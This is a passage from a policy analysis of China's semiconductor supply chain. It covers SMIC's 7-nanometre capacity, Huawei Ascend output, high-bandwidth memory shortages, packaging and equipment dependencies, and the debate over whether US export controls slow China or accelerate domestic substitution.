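A process that is expensive but workable for phone chips can therefore be unworkable for large AI chips. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that any defect ruins the whole chip. AI chip designers often include spare matrix units and switch off the faulty ones, so many chips with defects can still be used.

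Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, and TSMC made many of the dies Huawei used. For the Ascend 950 of 2026, which relies far more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

### Who gets the advanced capacity

Huawei has the biggest claim on this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, including about 1.07 million from the 950 series. Under the same 70% assumption, one wafer gives about 50 good 400 mm² dies, enough for 25 processors, or perhaps 20 if a fifth fail in packaging. At 20 processors per wafer, Huawei would need about 4,500 wafers a month for the 950 series. That is less than 8% of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2026, but more than a fifth of the 20,000 in Nikkei's report.

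Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that memory would soon replace SMIC's capacity as the limit on Huawei's AI chips. Other companies may still lack capacity, since a foundry can have enough wafers for its largest customer and still turn smaller ones away. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, judged in July that a shortage of capacity was a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chip companies than their ability to design chips. Huawei and the AI chip designer Cambricon are set to dominate China's market for AI server chips, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, so the other designers will have less to offer SMIC. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that even Huawei conceded in September that supply could not keep up.

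Phone chips also compete for this capacity. In 2025 SMIC gave a fairly small share of it to Ascend dies, because small phone processors have better yields and made more business sense. Xiaomi and Oppo had their own designs made at TSMC, so those orders didn't take up SMIC's capacity. The November 2026 rule on foreign foundries could push such orders back to China. If a phone maker moved 20 million processors a year to SMIC, each the size of the Kirin 9020, they would take about 5,200 wafers a month, more than Huawei needs for the whole 950 series.

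A company that designs RISC-V server processors needs far fewer wafers. To make 100,000 of the 64-core processors a year, at 240 good dies per wafer, it would need about 35 wafers a month. The Shanghai company would need about 280 a month for the same number of accelerators. SMIC could fit in either order if it wanted to, but a small customer has little bargaining power when the factory can sell every wafer to someone larger. The server company might do better on SMIC's 14-nanometre process, which is close to the 12-nanometre process the company used at TSMC and doesn't suit the most powerful AI chips. A RISC-V designer inside a big group, such as Alibaba's T-Head, has better prospects because its parent can promise large orders.

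More factories would help everyone. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's own factories to free capacity at SMIC for others, including Cambricon.

### Mature processes

Most RISC-V chips are microcontrollers, the small processors that run appliances, sensors and chargers. They usually need nothing finer than a 28-nanometre process, and many use much older ones. Chinese foundries have been making chips like these for years, and they don't need as much multi-patterning as they would for a 7-nanometre chip.

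Chinese foundries also have far more capacity for microcontrollers than for 7-nanometre-class chips. SMIC could process the equivalent of 1.1 million 8-inch (200-millimetre) wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. The high estimate for its 7-nanometre-class production, 60,000 300-millimetre wafers a month, is equivalent to 135,000 8-inch wafers, or about an eighth of that capacity. An 8-inch wafer holds about 7,600 microcontrollers with a 4 mm² die, so a company selling 10 million a year would need about 110 wafers a month, one ten-thousandth of SMIC's total.

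The foundries are nearly full, though. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in that quarter and plans to stay around 95%, keeping the rest for research. Hua Hong ran at nearly 103% of its nominal capacity (Global Times, *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%*, 2026). SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until at least mid-2028 (Ma, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, 2026). A microcontroller company may therefore have to wait longer and pay more, but customers elsewhere face the same boom, and foreign foundries can still take the company's orders without a US licence in most cases.

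Hsiao (2026) writes in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that the foundries have shown they can fill their factories, raise prices and make money on mature processes, largely on orders from Chinese customers. Chinese buyers accounted for 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make because each stack consists of several memory dies connected by vertical wires through the silicon. Three foreign companies sell nearly all of it. SK Hynix had 50% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

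On 2 December 2024 BIS announced controls on HBM exports to China, and exporters had until 31 December to comply fully. The controls cover even HBM2E. Chinese companies used the four weeks to stock up. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, bringing China's total to 13 million. That total would be enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight stacks each.

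Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate of Huawei's production that year shows how few of the chips use Chinese HBM:

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that isn't standard HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

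Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors. If the figures are about right, only 16% of Huawei's AI processors in 2026 have Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Half of these chips use no HBM. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to that in phones, which the Chinese company CXMT already makes in large quantities. It delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, which has HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched, and the 950DT for generating the answer, which depends more on memory speed. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei seems to have found a use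 for slower memory, though in a less versatile chip.

CXMT, China's largest memory company, is trying to fill the gap. It had sent samples of HBM3E to several Chinese AI chip designers by October 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) names T-Head and Cambricon among the recipients and reports that CXMT was making HBM3E in limited numbers by early December. 장's *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (2026) cites an analysis that put the yield at 40%, better than expected. CXMT may have improved its yield within two months, or the two figures may measure different things.

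Small differences in skill greatly affect how many stacks work. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 97% chance of working, 69% of the stacks work, compared with only 28% if the chance is 90%. If CXMT and SK Hynix pay the same for a wafer and SK Hynix's yield is 70%, a good stack costs CXMT 2.8 times as much at a yield of 25%, or 1.75 times as much at 40%.

China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is still far too limited to supply an industry. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese company had HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output of computing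 power would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The shortage is already raising prices for customers. Reuters' sources said that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September. If the Shanghai company moved its accelerator to SMIC, it would have to find an HBM stack in this market for each chip. The 64-core RISC-V server processor avoids the problem because it uses ordinary DDR memory, which CXMT sells in volume.

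### Packaging

China is much stronger in packaging. Chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. For an AI chip, the packager usually mounts the processor and its HBM on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon whose very fine wiring carries thousands of signals between them.

Good packaging can partly make up for poor yields at the foundry. Suppose the Shanghai company splits its 500 mm² accelerator into two 250 mm² dies. A wafer has room for about 240 of the smaller dies, and on the earlier assumptions 52% of them work, which gives 125 good dies, enough for 62 accelerators. The single large die gave only 30 accelerators per wafer. The real gain would be smaller, because the links between the dies take up area and some packages fail. Each failed package can waste two good processor dies along with scarce HBM.

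Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips in each of the next two generations. Epoch AI concludes that most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies or more dies per package, because SMIC's processes will improve little. Huawei also wants to stack processor dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first stacked phone chip has 54% more transistors for its footprint, but it doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are small and produce less heat, which escapes poorly from the middle of a stack. They use about 10 watts, while an AI chip uses hundreds.

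The packaging companies JCET and Tongfu have also been building capacity to stack CXMT's dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), work that SK Hynix and its rivals do themselves.

### Imported machines, parts and services

A Chinese factory still depends on foreign suppliers for much of its equipment:

| Equipment | Main foreign suppliers | Can China buy it? | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
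| EUV scanners | ASML | No | None in production |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML | Some models, as of 2025 | Not yet proven at 7 nm |
| Dry DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Generally | SMEE |
| Machines that fill HBM's vertical wires | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US controls apply | Still developing |
| Machines that bond dies directly together | Besi, EV Group | Yes | Naura |

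Lithography is the biggest gap. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that ASML could still sell China its NXT:1980 immersion scanner, even to some SMIC sites, although the machine can make 7-nanometre-class chips. SMIC's advanced production depends largely on scanners of this type. If the Dutch government stopped the sales, SMIC could keep running the machines it has but would struggle to add capacity.

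The best evidence of domestic replacement in lithography comes from SMEE, a Shanghai equipment maker. In November 2026 it said that several of its dry scanners were working on the production lines of leading Chinese chipmakers, had processed more than 10 million wafers in total and were available over 92% of the time, Ma reported in the state-run Global Times. If the company's figures are accurate, the machines are reliable enough for real factories. But dry scanners, which have no water between the lens and the wafer, can't print the finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines that could replace ASML's most advanced ones until after 2030.

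Hsiao names high-end metrology tools as another weak point. These tools measure whether each layer lines up and find defects too small for an ordinary microscope. SMIC needs them even more because multi-patterning gives it more layers to align.

The export controls do not cover most of the machines used in packaging to polish, align and bond dies. The Dutch company Besi, which leads in machines for bonding individual dies, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Some of these purchases may be stockpiling. Chinese companies are also developing substitutes. Naura showed a bonding machine in March 2026, and Hwatsing has become the leading Chinese supplier of polishing machines.

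Chinese chipmakers have also bought years' worth of foreign machines in advance. American controls often come with plenty of warning, and Japan and the Netherlands have tended to impose their own six months later or not at all, so Japanese and Dutch companies could keep selling. Huawei and its partners spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making them the world's fourth-largest buyer. CXMT stockpiled tools because it expected to be added to the US Entity List, which had not happened when Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025.

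Stockpiled machines still need spare parts, software updates and skilled engineers. BIS has restricted Americans from servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China since 2022, so factories have to rely on their own staff or on engineers from other countries. Parts are easier to get. Switzerland's VAT Group, for example, makes vacuum components used in many chipmaking machines, and in 2025 Swiss law allowed it to supply Chinese toolmakers.

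One of those toolmakers is SiCarrier, which Huawei set up to copy foreign equipment. It has raised $2.8 billion. A new machine has to run for months in a working factory before a chipmaker will trust it, and few chipmakers want to risk their wafers on one. According to TrendForce, JHICC, a memory company on the Entity List, lets Chinese suppliers try out equipment and materials on its production line.

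## Does using the remaining dependencies slow China or speed up replacement?

Using the remaining dependencies does both, on different timescales. Controls on foundries, memory and chipmaking machines have limited how many AI chips China can get, and will probably continue to until about 2030. They have also given Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers they would otherwise have passed over. Restricting design software is less effective, because a short cut-off like the one in 2025 delays Chinese designers only slightly but gives them a strong reason to look for other suppliers.

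### The case for tight controls

Supporters of controls point out that the substitutes are poor or in short supply. They emphasize manufacturing most, because a company can change its instruction set or buy a Chinese PHY but still needs a factory to make its chips.

AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank in Washington, accepts that controls have kept the best lithography machines out of China, but warns that the several hundred deep-ultraviolet machines already there can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei Ascend processors for the year, which would need about 3 million dies at two each, though TSMC made some of those dies. AEI concludes that the controls are too narrow and that the United States and its allies should also stop China from buying and upgrading older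 machines.

Supporters also doubt that selling chips to China keeps it dependent. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

### The case that controls speed up replacement

Critics argue that restrictions give Chinese buyers a reason to choose domestic tools. Suppose a Chinese design company would spend an extra $2 million per project if it used a weaker domestic tool, but would lose $30 million if an American vendor cut it off halfway through. The domestic tool becomes the better choice once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%. The Chinese vendor then gets revenue and bug reports that help it improve its next version. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes a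 similar effect on a national scale. China was already trying to reduce its reliance on American technology, but the controls drew in companies and institutes that had not been fully committed to that effort.

Reinsch and Junusova make this argument about design software in their October 2025 CSIS paper. They call it "designing out" when a Chinese company replaces an American supplier, and "designing around" when it adopts a different technology, such as RISC-V or packages made from several small dies. They fear that American vendors will lose the Chinese revenue that helps pay for research, on which design software companies spend over 30% of their sales.

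The paper combines market-share figures, a history of the controls, and case studies of Huawei and the software vendor Empyrean. It doesn't estimate what would have happened without the controls, and some of its evidence predates most of the controls. Reinsch and Junusova cite a fall in the American share of chip design revenue from more than 50% in 2015 to 46% in 2020, but the United States didn't put Huawei on the Entity List until 2019 or impose the broad controls until 2022.

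Two companies that sell to chipmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the paper along with SEMI's design software group, which represents such companies. Applied Materials had a particular stake. It agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over unlicensed exports to China, according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. The funding doesn't make the argument wrong, and the paper's conclusion is milder than its title. It judges that in chip design, a shortage of engineers and weak enforcement threaten American economic security more than designing out does.

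CSIS has no single position. Wessner (2026) takes a middle view in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Wessner therefore recommends that Washington keep them targeted and invest in innovation at home.

In a US-China Business Council survey of members whose export licences were stuck in review, 82% said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, Imran Khalid reports in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). These companies want faster licences, and a rival's readiness to take an order is weak evidence that its product is as good.

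### A count of stock market listings

*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026), published by TechRadar in September 2026, describes an analysis by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The bank's analysts looked at 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology firms, between 2022 and 2026, and sorted them by whether their business reduced China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

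24 Канал's *Санкції США мали неочікувано корисний ефект для Китаю, показують дані Morgan Stanley*, a Ukrainian account of the study, gives these results:

| Share of companies listing | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on a specific foreign chokepoint | Under 10% | Nearly 20% |
| Contributing to technological self-sufficiency in some way | 41% | About 60% |

Of the 21 chokepoint companies in 2026, 19 were in semiconductors. Investors are now financing more companies of this kind, but the study can't show that export controls are the reason, because companies usually list years after they are founded and some of the 2026 group must have started before the October 2022 controls.

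The Chinese government also influences which companies get to list. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) reported in June that Beijing was trying to increase listings of chip and AI companies. The mainland exchanges then accepted only six new applications between July and early November, after 242 in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny*. With swings that large, a count of listings partly measures how willing regulators are to allow them, and it doesn't measure whether anyone buys the companies' products.

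### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares how two American policies would affect computing power. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American AI chips through large American cloud providers. In the strict one, the United States enforces limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200.

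The figures below are the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in every column, but by 2030 the benefit depends heavily on how well Chinese factories perform. If they perform badly, Chinese firms have about 6% as much computing power as the United States under strict controls and 20% under the transactional policy. If they perform well, the figures are 20% and 33%.

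The table allows a rough test of the claim that controls backfire. The assumption most favourable to the critics is that strict controls guarantee the success of China's factories and a transactional policy guarantees their failure. The ratio in 2030 is then 5 under either policy, so on these numbers faster replacement could cancel out the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but not reverse it. The critics' case gets stronger after 2030, because China would own working factories under strict controls, while under a transactional policy it would still be renting computers that Washington could switch off.

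How much a lead in 2027 matters depends on how fast AI improves. Rhodium Group traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and others who favour tight controls think a fully automated version could give the leading country a decisive advantage within months. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, and others who oppose the controls expect ordinary, gradual progress. A 12-fold lead in 2027 would matter much more if Anthropic is right than if Huang is. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia would like to sell them chips.

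Rhodium Group does not expect either scenario to happen in full. It thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably produce a muddle, in which Beijing still pursues self-reliance. Its scenarios are about finished chips and access to them, so little in them applies to design software or interface blocks.

### Sales, products and output

If restrictions drive replacement, Chinese suppliers' sales should rise faster after each one. For design software, Reinsch and Junusova report that Chinese vendors' share of their home market nearly doubled in the two years around Huawei's listing, to 11.5% in 2020, then rose only to 12.5% by 2022. Huawei's troubles could have frightened other buyers into switching, but the figures are shaky. In another estimate in the same paper, the three American-based vendors had 90% of the Chinese market in 2021. That would leave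 10% for everyone else, less than Chinese vendors alone supposedly had in 2020.

Chinese vendors' home sales are small. The paper values the Chinese market at $1.69 billion in 2023, so their 12.5% share is worth about $210 million, less than the $270 million they spend each year on research and development. Investors and the state must be covering much of the difference. Synopsys's revenue in China fell by $176 million in its 2025 financial year. If Chinese vendors had picked up all of that, their home sales would have nearly doubled, but some customers probably postponed their purchases instead.

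A Chinese chipmaker's sales can rise sharply after an export restriction without the restriction being the direct cause. China Money Network's *China's IPO Boom Driven by AI and Robotics Gains Momentum* (2026) reports that revenue at the memory maker CXMT rose more than 700% in a year, to 50.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. BIS had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China just over a year earlier, but CXMT had barely begun making that kind of memory. Nearly all of its growth came from ordinary memory, which foreign companies could still sell to China.

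Huawei is the clearest case of a restriction leading to a new product. It wrote its own design software after losing normal access to American tools, but six years later even Huawei claimed only that the software worked down to 14 nanometres. The restriction led to a substitute, as critics would predict, though one that was still well behind, as supporters would expect.

Output of AI chips has clearly grown. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that domestic suppliers would have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. But a share can rise without any extra production. If Chinese companies sell 40 chips and foreign companies sell 60, the domestic share is 40%. Blocking half the imports raises it to 57%, even though Chinese factories have made no more chips and customers have 30 fewer.

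CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that one aim of the October 2022 controls was to prevent China from designing and making its own high-end chips. China does both anyway, but the controls have limited how many it makes, largely through the shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

### The missing comparison

None of this evidence shows how China's industry would have developed without export controls, and China was paying to replace foreign technology long before the controls began. In the late 1990s the government gave 100 million yuan to seven chip design companies, including Empyrean. Its main chip investment fund backed Empyrean again in 2018, the year before Huawei's listing. The American chip industry's trade association estimates that the Chinese government will spend well over $150 billion on semiconductors from 2014 through 2030, according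 to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*.

China has had its largest success in replacing foreign suppliers in older chips, which export controls have mostly left alone. CSIS reports that Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the world total. Much of that growth came before 2022. This suggests that subsidies and a big home market can drive a lot of replacement by themselves. Fear of future controls may have helped too, since some buyers switched to domestic chips as a precaution.

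Economists can partly answer this question by comparing companies that the United States has restricted with similar unrestricted ones, before and after the restriction. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses this method to study the finances of the targeted firms. The method is less suited to studying replacement. When BIS lists Huawei, the Chinese software and equipment companies that benefit may be unlisted, which would put them in the comparison group. BIS also tends to choose companies that are already doing well, as it did with Empyrean in 2024, so a listed company's later growth may have nothing to do with the listing.

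Most plausibly, subsidies helped create Chinese suppliers, and export controls pushed customers toward them. A subsidy can pay Empyrean to write a design tool, but it can't easily persuade a chip designer to risk a $40 million mask set on it, whereas the threat of losing access to Synopsys's tools might.

### Software, interface blocks and foundries as tools

Washington could in principle use any of the three dependencies to put pressure on Chinese designers, but they differ a good deal as policy tools:

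| Test | Design software | Interface blocks | Foundry access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon a cut-off hurts | Months or years, as licences expire | When a designer needs a new process or memory standard | At the next delivery |
| Ways around it | Old licences, shell companies, some piracy | Designs already delivered, Chinese vendors | Front companies, false descriptions of chips |
| Governments needed | Mainly the United States | The United States, plus Taiwan and others | The United States, with help from Taiwan and South Korea |
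| Likely retaliation | Rare earths, as in 2025 | Similar, though China has less at stake | Rare earths and other chip materials |

Restricting **design software** requires the fewest governments to cooperate, because all three leading vendors run their businesses from the United States. But the software is easier to smuggle than a factory's output. Reinsch and Junusova describe the weapons maker Norinco buying tools through intermediaries in Singapore and the British Virgin Islands, and a subsidiary of a restricted defence electronics group buying them through Hong Kong. They also cite an industry estimate that 30–40% of all use of design software involves pirated licences.

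Piracy works much less well for advanced chips. Foundries update their process files about once a month and build licence checks into them, so a cracked tool soon becomes outdated and the foundry may notice it. Reinsch and Junusova doubt that large-scale piracy is feasible below 28 nanometres. They think using a shell company or an old licence is more practical.

**Interface blocks** give the US the least leverage. A company that already has the layout of a PHY can keep using it in the same process, whatever BIS does next. A ban starts to matter when the company changes foundries or needs to connect to a newer generation of memory. By then it can often turn to a Chinese vendor, at least if TSMC makes its chips. A ban on American blocks would push customers towards Chinese vendors, which need them most.

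**Foundry access** is the strongest of the three. TSMC reportedly began holding back orders within days of the November 2026 rule. Customers can evade the controls, as the Sophgo case suggests, but they have to deceive the foundry about a physical product that anyone can later take apart. American law applies to TSMC and Samsung even without their governments' consent, though enforcement is much easier with it.

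How much the loss of TSMC slows China also depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which don't appear in the table. If they keep letting China buy older chipmaking machines and parts, Chinese foundries can expand and the loss will matter less each year. This is why AEI puts lithography first.

China can retaliate in the same way against any of these measures, so its response will depend mainly on how much a given cut-off hurts. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use. According to Scowcroft, Chinese pressure over rare earths led the United States to pause its rule on affiliates of listed companies. The threat could weaken over time. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that reserves and second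 suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage, even though the American chip industry can't realistically become self-sufficient.

All four tests assume that China needs the product it is losing. Mark Dallas, writing for the Wilson Center, argues that a chokepoint works only if the supply chain runs in a straight line and ends in something China can't do without. An AI company that can't get a 7-nanometre accelerator may rent one abroad or use a larger number of weaker chips. Controls on foundries are therefore much less effective if nobody enforces the limits on remote access. Rhodium Group holds a similar view, that either policy has to start by closing those loopholes.

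### Could RISC-V weaken the controls indirectly?

RISC-V doesn't change a chip's TPP or its need for a foundry, but it could still help Chinese companies get more out of the chips they have, most likely through software.

Each AI chip company has to write software that turns a developer's model into commands for its own matrix units. Suppose five Chinese companies each need 200 engineer-years of software, including 120 for parts they could share if they used a common instruction set, such as compilers and operating system support. They would need 1,000 engineer-years working separately, but only 520 if they shared those parts, and could use the other 480 to make their chips easier to use. The saving would be smaller in practice, because companies usually invent their own matrix commands, and much of the difficult work is in writing software for those commands.

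Better software could partly make up for a shortage of chips. If it let customers use half of an accelerator's peak speed rather than a third, 100,000 accelerators would do the work that previously took 150,000, with no change in each accelerator's TPP.

There is little direct evidence that this is happening because of RISC-V. Reinsch and Junusova report that Huawei's chip design unit has been working to replace Arm's technology with RISC-V designs, and that the 2025 software cut-off added to Chinese interest in open instruction sets, but they give no figures for either. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* describes Chinese companies building software and AI models for domestic hardware. That hardware includes Huawei's Ascend chips, which use Huawei's own software, so a shared Chinese software base could develop with only a minor role for RISC-V.

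If RISC-V did become the common base, it would also weaken the case for selling China more American chips. Huang's argument depends on Chinese developers continuing to use American hardware, and portable software would make it easier for them to switch.

RISC-V could also lower the cost of starting a chip company. According to Reinsch and Junusova, China had 3,243 chip design firms in 2022, 433 more than a year earlier, but their figures don't separate the effect of RISC-V from that of subsidies or rising demand. For microcontrollers, more firms probably mean more products, since Chinese foundries can make them in large numbers. For AI chips, a new firm mostly competes for SMIC's 7-nanometre wafers and scarce high-bandwidth memory. It adds another design, but it increases China's computing power only if it uses those supplies better than the company it displaces.
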